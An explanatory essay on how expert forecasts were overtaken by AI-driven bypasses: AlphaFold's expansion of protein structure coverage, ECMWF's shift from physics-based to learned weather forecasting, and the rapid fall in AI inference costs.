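| Residues with any usable structure or model | 48% | 76% |
| Residues with a high-quality structure or model | 31% | 50% |
| Proteins with no coverage at all | 5,027 | 29 |

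Coverage had risen from 6.3% in 1995 to 48%, or about 1.7 points a year. At that pace, reaching 76% would have taken about another 17 years. The 76% includes seven points from predictions that AlphaFold rated as low-confidence, and without them the total is 69%.

These figures can't strictly settle either forecast, because both forecasts were about all known proteins and Porta-Pardo and colleagues accepted more distant templates than Nair and colleagues did. But Porta-Pardo and colleagues found that AlphaFold added even more coverage in the other species they checked, including important disease-causing bacteria. The forecast of 55% by 2029, or by the 2040s without the initiative, was therefore almost certainly far too slow. The 2009 forecast that coverage would be complete around 2024 was fairly close, but largely by luck, since measured structures and their templates still covered less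 than half of human residues when AlphaFold arrived. This was a bypass, because even perfect knowledge of future laboratory output would not have given the right answer.

Predicting one more structure costs very little. DeepMind reported that one of AlphaFold 2's networks took about a minute to process a protein of 384 residues on a single graphics chip. Users often run five networks and keep the best result. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the five runs cost about 30 cents, plus some computing time to find related sequences. Structures already in the database are free to download.

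Most of the fixed cost was in the training data. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* notes that AlphaFold 2's training set came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit their structures. Replacing 170,000 structures at $100,000 each would cost $17 billion, but DeepMind got them free. Unlike optical fibre, which didn't need satellites, AlphaFold depended on results from the laboratory methods it bypassed, much as learned weather models depend on decades of processed observations.

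The Protein Structure Initiative contributed to that archive, and its emphasis on unfamiliar families may have helped AlphaFold more than it helped the biologists who complained about it. Michalska and Joachimiak credit structural genomics programmes with supplying both training data and test proteins for the contest. Joachimiak ran one of the initiative's largest centres, so he is partly defending his own work, but a network does need varied examples to learn from.

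### Where prediction still falls short

AlphaFold gives no usable prediction for 27% of human residues. Many of these are in disordered regions, parts of a protein that have no fixed shape on their own, so a single predicted structure would be misleading. AlphaFold gave confidence scores below 50 out of 100 to 78% of the residues that other software classed as disordered. Some other proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one.

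AlphaFold's accuracy also varies across the tree of life. Arcadia Science (2024) examined all 214 million proteins in the AlphaFold database and found that some branches of life were heavily over-represented and that this bias was associated with differences in prediction accuracy. A biologist studying an obscure organism may therefore get less reliable predictions than one studying a common bacterium.

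Predicting how a drug binds is harder still. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, models proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. In 2025 Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested it and three similar programs by altering the pocket where a molecule normally binds, sometimes filling it with bulky amino acids. The molecule should no longer have fitted, but the programs often put it in the same place. They had apparently learned where such molecules usually sit without learning all the physics that keeps them there. This matters in drug design because chemists often want to know how a change will affect binding.

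Laboratories also do a lot of work that isn't meant to increase coverage. Chandonia and Brenner found that more than 70% of the protein domains (compact units within a protein) that traditional laboratories had solved over ten years came from proteins whose structure was already known. Researchers were studying these proteins with a mutation, or with a drug or another protein attached. By early 2021, scientists had deposited over 1,200 structures of proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19. A single predicted shape for each viral protein could not have replaced all of them.

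Predictions can even make laboratory work cheaper, because crystallographers can use a predicted shape to fill in information missing from their X-ray data. According to Michalska and Joachimiak, deposits in the Protein Data Bank rose from 2,814 in 2001 to 10,819 in 2016. Laboratories have still added more than 10,000 structures a year since AlphaFold 2 appeared, and the archive's funders have renewed their support at a higher level. A forecaster in 2014 could have predicted the number of laboratory structures reasonably well by extending past growth, but the forecast of coverage failed.

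## Weather forecasting by supercomputers and by learned models

In 2016, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) planned to improve its forecasts over the next decade by running a much finer simulation of the atmosphere on much larger computers. By 2025 it was also running a neural network that beat the simulation on most measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The network had learned from data that the simulation helped produce, much as AlphaFold learned from protein structures determined in laboratories. ECMWF's researchers had published the first paper on the idea in 2018, but decided that it probably wouldn't be useful.

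ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that forecasts the weather up to about two weeks ahead for 35 member and cooperating states. Meteorologists widely regard its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), as the best in the world.

### How a physics-based forecast works

A forecast starts with observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, balloons and ground stations. ECMWF used about 40 million a day in 2016, which still left gaps. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021, *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*). A program combines the new observations with a recent short-range forecast, allowing for errors in both. The result, called an analysis, is the best estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere.

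The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for the movement of air, mass and energy in each one. It calculates the weather a few minutes ahead, then repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the forecast date. It uses separate approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a box.

Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast goes on. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 40 of the 50 predict a storm in Paris, the chance of a storm there is roughly 80%.

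Halving the distance between grid points gives four times as many columns of air to calculate. The model also has to take shorter time steps, because the calculation can become unstable if the weather crosses too many boxes in one step. As a rough rule,

computing needed ∝ 1 / (grid spacing)³

so halving the spacing takes about eight times as much computing. Adding vertical layers or more detailed physics raises the cost further.

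### The plan for a 5 km grid

In its strategy for 2016–2025, ECMWF aimed to refine its ensemble's grid from 18 km to 5 km, which it described as the limit of what its science and expected computing capacity would allow. The finer grid was meant to extend skilful forecasts of dangerous weather by three to six days, so that by 2025 ECMWF could predict a major windstorm an average of ten days ahead (ECMWF, 2016).

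Going from 18 km to 5 km takes about 47 times as much computing by the cube rule. ECMWF's *Shaping the future of supercomputing in numerical weather prediction*, from about 2017, put the increase needed for better and timely forecasts at 100 to 1,000 times. A set of ECMWF slides shows where a factor of 1,000 could come from. The model at the time had 10 million grid points, 100 levels and 10 variables, or 10 billion numbers. A future one would have 500 million points, 200 levels and 100 variables, or 10 trillion numbers. Its grid would have about one point per square kilometre of the Earth's surface, much finer than the 2025 target.

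The 2017 article mentioned artificial intelligence only as a way to speed up parts of the simulation. Neural networks might replace the time-consuming calculations for clouds and radiation. They would be faster but less accurate, and ECMWF would have to retrain them whenever the rest of the model changed.

By early 2019, ECMWF expected to fall well short of the computing power needed for a 5 km ensemble. In July 2025 the physics-based ensemble had a 9 km grid, which by the cube rule takes about 8 times the computing of the 18 km version, while a 5 km grid would take about 47 times. ECMWF had meanwhile planned to work towards an even finer ensemble grid of 3 to 4 km, according to *Stratégie 2021–2030 du CEPMMT*, the French summary of its strategy.

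ECMWF missed its 5 km target because it didn't get the computing power the target depended on, which was an ordinary planning error. But even a forecaster who knew exactly how much computing the IFS would need, and how accurate it would become, would have been wrong about how much computing a better ten-day forecast would take, because learned models bypassed the IFS's relationship between computing and accuracy.

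### What meteorologists expected of machine learning

*Machine Learning for weather predictions at ECMWF* (Dueben, 2020) describes ECMWF's very simple 2018 experiment, in which the network forecast only the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Maps of this height show large-scale weather patterns. The network worked on a coarse grid of 60 by 31 points and learned hourly changes from more than 65,000 past maps. Its errors were similar to those of a comparably simple physics model.

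Dueben, who coordinated ECMWF's work on machine learning, asked on one slide whether this was the future and answered "Unlikely". The network's simulations were unstable, nobody knew how to make them more complex, and there were only about 40 years of data. Dueben gave a better forecast on another slide, where the possibilities for the next ten years ranged from no lasting effect to the replacement of conventional models, and the uncertainty was still very large.

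Schultz and colleagues considered whether a neural network could replace the whole process, from observations to finished forecasts. They thought it was "not inconceivable" that physics-based models would one day become obsolete, but said that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. They also expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks. As late as October 2021, Durran presented a network that forecast six quantities on a grid of roughly 150 km (*Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*).

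In January 2021 ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning. It set 13 milestones for the first five years, including at least five machine learning applications in daily operations by the end of 2023 and two that would speed up parts of the conventional model by 2025. It envisioned machine learning fully integrated into the existing forecasting process by 2031. None of the milestones was to replace the conventional model. Forecasting with neural networks was one of 25 projects in an appendix, and the next step listed for it was to try a different kind of grid.

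Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF wrote in *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (2023) that operational use had seemed improbable, so the approach "was not a wise investment of ECMWF resources". At the time of that judgement, learned models were about as accurate as the IFS running on a 200 km grid, more than 20 times coarser than the 9 km grid of its best single forecast. That comparison would have suggested that learned models had a very long way to go.

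In 2020, ECMWF researchers contributed to WeatherBench, a public dataset with standard scores for comparing learned weather models. The dataset let machine learning researchers work on weather forecasting without first becoming meteorologists.

### From Keisler to GraphCast

The new models learned from ERA5, a record of past global weather. ECMWF made it by running one version of its physics-based system over decades of old observations to fill the gaps consistently. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere every hour on a grid of about 31 km.

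According to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, a history published for the centre's 50th anniversary, independent researcher Ryan Keisler released a graph neural network for weather forecasting in February 2022. The network passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh covering the globe, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of the US government's main global model.

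A week later, the chip company NVIDIA released FourCastNet, the first learned model to use a grid as fine as about 28 km. A timeline by Chantry (2026) in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System* lists it as roughly 10,000 times faster and more energy-efficient than the IFS.

In November 2022 the Chinese technology company Huawei released Pangu-Weather. Its developers trained separate networks for time steps of between 1 and 24 hours, then combined them to reach the forecast date in as few steps as possible, so errors had fewer chances to build up. They were the first to claim that their model beat the IFS on most variables, and they also reported that it forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better.

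Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December. It extended Keisler's approach with a finer grid and long-distance links in the mesh, which let information cross the globe in fewer steps. According to ECMWF's history, GraphCast's developers claimed that it beat the IFS on over 99% of variables and forecast times. That figure excludes the upper atmosphere, and the published paper's main result was 90%.

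So learned models went from the accuracy of a 200 km simulation to that of the world's best simulation in about a year. Some of what Schultz and colleagues thought was missing came from other fields. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, note that the leading models used transformers, first developed for language, and graph networks, which date from 2009. They also credit large technology companies, which had the computing power and specialists that weather researchers lacked. Someone who followed only meteorology would have missed most of this progress, much as a structural biologist could have missed the growth in DNA sequenced from seawater.

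Dueben's three obstacles were also less serious than they looked. Developers reduced the instability by training networks to make several forecasts in a row, which taught them to handle their own errors. New designs and more computing made larger models possible. The 40 years of data were enough. The models that succeeded mostly lacked the physical constraints that Schultz and colleagues expected to be decisive.

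### Why a learned forecast is so cheap

A typical learned model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead:

x(t + 6h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6h))

The learned model predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for its next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The IFS, a conventional physics model, takes 1,600 steps of nine minutes each. A physics model would be unstable with six-hour steps, but a network can learn to predict the next state without calculating what happens in between.

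A learned model also tracks much less of the atmosphere. ECMWF found that the early models could forecast accurately with about 13 vertical levels and a few basic variables, without representing clouds explicitly. The table compares the IFS with ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The figures come from ECMWF and from *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024).

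| For one ten-day forecast | IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 9 km | About 30 km |
| Vertical levels | 137 | 13 |
| Time step | 9 minutes | 6 hours |
| Number of steps | 1,600 | 40 |
| Hardware | About 50 computer nodes | One graphics chip |
| Running time | About 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

ECMWF estimates that a learned model cuts the energy needed to run a forecast by a factor of about 1,000. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the Pangu-Weather paper, implies an even larger gap, reporting that a physics-based forecast can take hours on hundreds of nodes.

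Part of the saving comes from AIFS's coarser grid. By the cube rule, running the IFS on a 28 km grid instead of a 9 km one would cut its computing about 30-fold, so on equal grids AIFS's advantage would be nearer 30-fold than 1,000-fold. But the full saving applies for someone who wants next week's temperature, because AIFS usually forecasts it more accurately despite its coarser grid.

The fixed cost of training is also modest if the training data already exist. ECMWF trained AIFS in about a week on 64 graphics chips, or nearly 11,000 chip-hours. At the $3 an hour used earlier for AlphaFold, that is about $32,000. One ten-day forecast costs about 13 cents to run, and spreading the training cost over 100,000 forecasts adds about 32 cents to each. These figures exclude the cost of staff, failed experiments, and the supercomputing and observations behind ERA5.

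They also leave out data assimilation, which AIFS doesn't replace. If assimilation and other remaining work took half of a weather centre's computing, eliminating the computing for the forecast itself would only halve the total. Anyone who can download ECMWF's analysis and run a forecast from it saves a much larger share. ECMWF is testing a portable version of its system with forecasters in Malawi, who can use it without a supercomputer.

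### ECMWF checks the results, then builds its own model

There were good reasons to doubt the early results. Developers had trained the models to minimise squared errors, which can improve a model's score by blurring its forecasts. They had also started their test forecasts from ERA5, which includes observations that arrive too late for a real forecast. In early 2023 ECMWF became the first weather centre to run the outside models in real time.

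Chantry and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather rivaled the IFS even when both started from the same conditions and were compared with direct observations. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of 2018 cyclones about as well as the IFS over the first five days, but it forecast much too weak winds for Cyclone Freddy in 2023. Blurring and late observations explained some of its good scores, but not most of the improvement.

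ECMWF then changed course quickly, starting a machine learning project in the summer of 2023 and running an experimental version of AIFS by October. In tests on 2022 weather, Lang and colleagues found that AIFS's errors were about 10% lower than the IFS's for many quantities. At longer ranges, AIFS could forecast more than 12 hours further ahead with the same accuracy, so its forecast for seven and a half days ahead was about as accurate as the IFS's for seven.

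ECMWF made its learned model, AIFS, operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for the paths of tropical cyclones. An ensemble of 51 learned forecasts followed on 1 July. ECMWF (2025) said the ensemble was up to 20% more accurate than the physics-based system for measures such as surface temperature, ran more than ten times faster and used about 1,000 times less energy.

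The learned models have made a good forecast very cheap, but their gains in accuracy are much smaller, and they haven't made the weather predictable several days further ahead. A 12-hour improvement is far less than the three to six days that ECMWF had hoped to add by 2025, although that target was for dangerous weather, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

In its strategy for 2025–2034, ECMWF made it a priority to put AIFS into operation, four years after the roadmap that left neural-network forecasting to an appendix. It had published the first paper and supplied the data, so it could catch up almost as soon as others showed that the idea worked. The mistaken forecast of 2021 therefore delayed it by perhaps a year or two.

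In May 2026 ECMWF released a second version of AIFS, which also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the latest IFS. ECMWF stopped running the outside models at the same time (ECMWF, 2026).

Learned models are now moving into longer forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. With a grid spacing of about 100 km, it still matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. In the 2016 strategy, better long-range forecasts were one reason for building a finer, more detailed simulation.

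### Weak storms and borrowed physics

AIFS still underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, partly because ECMWF trained the single-forecast version to minimise the average squared error. The prediction that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. If a town has an equal chance of winds of 20 or 60 metres per second, the best prediction by this measure is 40, which is certain to be wrong and is too low if the storm hits. Uncertainty grows with time, so forecasts for later days look smoother. Cyclones are also too weak in ERA5, the data from which the network learns.

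For the ensemble, ECMWF used a different score, the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, and X and X′ are two forecasts drawn from the ensemble. A lower score is better. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when they differ from one another. A network that predicted 20 half the time and 60 the other half would score better than one that predicted 40 every time, which would get no credit for spread. ECMWF says NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted this approach.

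Unprecedented weather is harder for learned models to predict. Before Dubai's floods of April 2024, experimental versions of AIFS predicted far more rain than the model's usual range for the area, though still less than fell. They had probably learned from heavy rain elsewhere. But when researchers at the University of Chicago removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data, their network couldn't predict storms of that strength. A learned model can apply what it learned in one region to another, but it may fail on an event that has never happened anywhere. ECMWF gives the effect of a volcanic eruption on the weather as an example, and keeps the IFS partly as a backup for such cases.

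The IFS also has a finer grid and produces many forecasts that AIFS doesn't. Some of the finer detail matters to users, because AIFS's 30 km grid can't show how wind or rain varies between neighbouring valleys.

AIFS also gets its starting conditions from the physics-based system, the IFS, and a change to the IFS can damage its forecasts. After one IFS update changed the soil moisture in the analysis, AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a problem ECMWF (2026) called "Rain Pox". ECMWF released a corrected version in August 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). When Clare and colleagues tested the original AIFS with the 2026 IFS update, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%. ECMWF had to retrain AIFS and release both systems on the same day. In 2017, when ECMWF was considering neural networks only for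 clouds and radiation, it already expected to need this kind of retraining.

ECMWF is still developing the IFS, and it has begun producing ERA6, a new record of past weather that will cover more than 75 years. ECMWF expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

A learned model may eventually need neither a physics-based analysis nor a record of past weather. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns only from observations. It uses the latest 30 hours of observations to estimate the state of the atmosphere, then forecasts from there. ECMWF now runs it in real time, although it uses only some of the available observations. Schultz and colleagues asked about this kind of complete replacement in 2021. In 2025 ECMWF thought a fully learned system was likely in the future, but the prototype's forecasts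 were still less accurate than those of the IFS.

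## The cost of running AI models

ECMWF can run a ten-day weather forecast on its learned model for about 13 cents. In 2023, two forecasters estimated that an AI system with human-level abilities, if anyone knew how to build one, would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run. Both are costs of *inference*, which means running a trained model rather than training it. Many forecasts about AI and work depend on inference costs, because employers deciding whether to use AI will compare them with wages.

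Language models read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three-quarters of an English word. Companies usually charge by the million tokens, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for those it reads.

### Brains, chips and $25 an hour

The 2023 estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had a doctorate in transistor physics, worked at OpenAI. They estimated the probability that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps gave them 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, was that the cost of running AI equivalent to one person would fall below $25 an hour.

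Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimated how much computation the brain does. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each fires about once a second. Counting one arithmetic operation per firing gives 10^15 operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was far too low. Other researchers had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single biological one, so they multiplied the figure by 1,000. They multiplied it by another 100 because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and each opportunity to fire requires computation whether or not the neuron fires. This brought their estimate to between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second.

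NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do about 10^15 useful operations a second. If matching a brain takes 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, it would require 100,000 to a million of these chips. At an assumed large-scale rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, that would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The higher figure would have to fall 100,000-fold to reach $25 an hour.

Chips alone couldn't do that. Between NVIDIA's 2020 and 2023 chips, computing per dollar had grown 2.1-fold, or about 27% a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would increase it a little under 40-fold and leave five years to build everything. Even that looked optimistic, because the price of a transistor had stopped falling. Power was another obstacle, since a million H100s would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour.

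The rest of the fall had to come from AI needing less computation than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had no idea how much it would need, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from 10^16 operations a second or less up to 10^25 or more. They also gave chips a 98% chance of improving at least 10-fold per dollar, 48% for 100-fold, 8% for 1,000-fold and 2% for 10,000-fold. The lowest level of computation gets below $25 with a 10-fold improvement in chips, the next one up needs 100-fold, and so on:

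0.1 × (0.98 + 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02) ≈ 0.16

The grid is coarse, and several combinations that come out at almost exactly $25 count as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the answer to about 26%.

A more important weakness is that the forecast includes a trend only for chips. The ten equal chances for how much computation AI will need don't depend on the date, so they would be the same for 2033 as for 2043. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were 99% sure that if cheap human-level AI arrived by 2043, it would be because it needed much less computation than a brain. Similarly, in 1981 ARINC's engineers included fibre in their comparison but didn't project further falls in its cost.

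Nobody can score a forecast for 2043 yet, but current prices are already very far from the 2023 starting point. *Commodifying thinking* gives the price of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, as $50 per million tokens written. At 100 tokens a second, an hour of continuous writing comes to $18, plus the cost of what the model reads. That $18 does not yet buy the human-level worker Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the group's *Our latest work*.

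### How fast the cost has fallen

A more immediate worry in 2023 was whether search companies could afford chatbots. That February, Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption* that each ChatGPT answer cost OpenAI 0.36 cents in computing. They calculated that putting the same model behind every Google search would cost about $36 billion a year. The estimate was reasonable for early 2023 but would have been a very bad guide to costs in the following years.

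In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their measure, this is six times as fast as the cost of computing fell and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries did.

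A 13-fold fall each year compounds to about 47-fold over 18 months. The fall was much steeper on one science test, GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model scored 75% at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 725-fold (the rounded prices here give 750-fold). Chips improving by 27% a year would have cut the cost only 1.4-fold over the same period.

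The science test is less of an exception than it looks, because the fall in cost slows over time. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of reaching that score is falling about 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling 4.7-fold a year. A forecaster who extended the early rate for two years would expect a total fall of about 5,600-fold, but if the rate slowed steadily over that period, the total would be about 350-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

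*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower decline, with the cost of achieving a given test score falling about 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value at the time. The paper combines the number of tokens each model used on a test with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its data start later than Epoch's and may miss some unusually fast early progress.

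Even at the slower of these rates, about 5-fold a year, the $36 billion search estimate shrinks to less than $300 million in three years. At 13-fold a year, it shrinks to $16 million. Google began showing AI-written answers above many search results in 2024, and the operating income of its parent company, Alphabet, rose from $84 billion in 2023 to $112 billion in 2024. AI answers therefore didn't ruin the search business, though this isn't a direct test of the estimate, because Google didn't use the 2023 version of ChatGPT or put an answer on every search.

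### Why following one model's price misses the fall

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of 21,024 list prices, gives the most cautious figures. Zhu tracked each model's price per token from month to month, as statistical agencies often do for software. Between January 2025 and July 2026 these prices fell by about 7% a year. Zhu also estimated each model's capability from its test scores and compared the prices of equally capable models. On that measure the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 59%.

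All of that larger fall came from new models. Companies released more capable models at about the price of older ones, or much cheaper models that were about as good, and left their old prices unchanged. Half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. This is a small-scale bypass in which the old model is the incumbent. Its price follows a clean, nearly flat line, while newer models lower the cost of doing the same job.

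A fall of 40% a year is 1.7-fold, far less than 13-fold. The figures differ partly because Zhu measured prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye looked only for the cheapest model that could do the task. Roodman and Bye also measured the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. But even the prices of the cheapest models at each level of capability fell more slowly in Zhu's data than in Epoch's. Zhu's index also stopped falling between January and July 2026.

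Zhu tried to measure the cost of a completed task, but the data were too limited to show whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single date in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models used in Epoch's estimate.

Zhu's work raises a problem for all such estimates. Models may have seen test questions during training, which makes them look more capable than they are. When Zhu dropped six suspect tests, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline shrank considerably under two of the three methods. If small, cheap models gain the most from leaked questions, then 13-fold a year overstates how fast the price of useful work is falling. But when the measured fall is several hundredfold, the bias would have to be very large for chips to explain the true fall.

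### Where the savings came from

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model for free and run it, so its price should stay close to the cost of the computing. To estimate progress in the models and the software that runs them, they took the price decline for open-weight models and divided out the improvement in chips, which they put at a 30% fall in cost each year. Prices fell faster overall than for open-weight models, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much sellers' margins shrank. The table shows the yearly factors their estimates imply for GPQA Diamond and for a mathematics test modelled on a school competition.

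| Source of the yearly fall in cost | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Better chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Thinner margins and other differences | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All together | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The factors multiply. On a logarithmic scale, models and software account for about 70% of the science decline, and chips, the best-understood part of the trend, account for about 20%. The ranges are wide, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the factor of 3.2. The margins row is the remainder after the other two factors.

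Much of the software progress comes from sharing each chip among many users. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. If a model takes up 60 gigabytes and the chip reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, it can read the whole model 50 times a second, so a single user gets 50 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $17 per million tokens. With *batching*, the chip works on many users' requests each time it reads the model. If 100 users share it, the cost falls to about 17 cents per million tokens, as long as the chip has enough memory and arithmetic capacity for all of them.

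Lower numerical precision helps in the same way. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the amount of data the chip has to read, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

Developers also build models called *mixtures of experts*, which send each token to a few specialised blocks and skip the others. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, mixtures of experts offered the best value at higher scores, while conventional models were still the best value at the lowest scores. They caution that the mixtures of experts were often newer and may have had other advantages.

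*Caching* matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as running programs or searching the web. An agent typically rereads everything so far before each step. Over 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, it reads about 2.5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The provider can store the earlier calculations and charge about a tenth as much for the repeated tokens, which cuts the cost of reading to about a seventh.

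Finally, a smaller model can often do what a larger one did a year earlier, because developers train it for longer, on better data or on a stronger model's outputs. This moves cost from running the model to building it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computation in training can cut the computation needed for each use roughly 10-fold. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on training and $1 per task, or $300 million on training and 10 cents per task. The second option becomes cheaper after about 320 million tasks. A popular model can reach that number quickly, so growing use gives developers a reason to spend more on training to lower the cost of each use.

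Some of these gains can't go on for long. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts lower precision and similar engineering improvements in a category that always has a ceiling. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory, but nobody can repeat that step many times, because a stored number needs about one bit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found four companies' best models almost level in users' ratings, which pushes the companies to compete on cost. But margins can't stay below zero for long, so this part of the decline is limited too. Shrinking models may also have a limit, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that below some size a model may be too small for the job.

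### Better answers take more tokens

Although a fixed level of ability got cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and reasoning models use far more tokens than other models. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and longer chains generally produce better results. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on one set of visual puzzles. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but slightly beating the best score takes 100 times as many, achieving the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

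Some of the improvement in test scores therefore comes from spending more to run the models. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond among the best-value models rose about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on mathematics and programming tests.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord applies the same concern to agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. That length has grown exponentially, but the well-known graphs leave out the cost of the work. Ord notes that over about seven years, models grew roughly 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. Without efficiency gains, the computation per task would have risen about 400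 million-fold.

Employers care about the cost of an AI agent per hour of human work it replaces. If the tasks agents can complete get three times longer each year and the cost of completing them also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost rises faster, agents can become less economical to use even as they become more capable. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

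METR's data also support a more optimistic reading. The cost of an agent relative to a person doing the same task has not risen from one leading model to the next, and among tasks that models complete, this ratio is no higher for long tasks than for short ones. Limiting an agent to 1/32 of the human cost barely slows the growth in the length of tasks it can complete, which still doubles about every three months. For a four-hour task by a programmer paid $100 an hour, that limit is $12.50.

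This is consistent with the rising cost of record scores. An agent that takes on longer tasks will cost more per task even if it costs no more per hour of work replaced. Companies trying to set a record will also pay for a last few points that an ordinary customer wouldn't buy. The optimistic reading is therefore probably a better guide to whether an employer can afford an agent than the cost of a record score, which is more useful for estimating what it costs to be first.

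### The total bill

Spending on AI computing has risen even as inference has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic's totals include training and research, so they overstate what it pays to serve customers.

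At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend nearly $40 billion in a year, about 92 times what it spent in 2023. Demand for AI chips across the industry still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, so cheaper answers have not created a surplus of chips.

If a customer's spending rises 4-fold while the cost of model output of a given quality falls 13-fold, the customer could buy 52 times as much output of that quality. In practice, people use some of the saving to do more and some to move to a better model, both on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

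### Is the next answer almost free?

Running an AI model costs very little when the job stays the same. A thousand answers to graduate-level science questions cost 40 cents, or four hundredths of a cent each. AlphaFold and AI weather models are cheap to run because their jobs are fixed. A biologist who has the structure of a protein doesn't usually need a version that took 100 times more computing, and a weather forecast for Tuesday needs no more computing once it has run.

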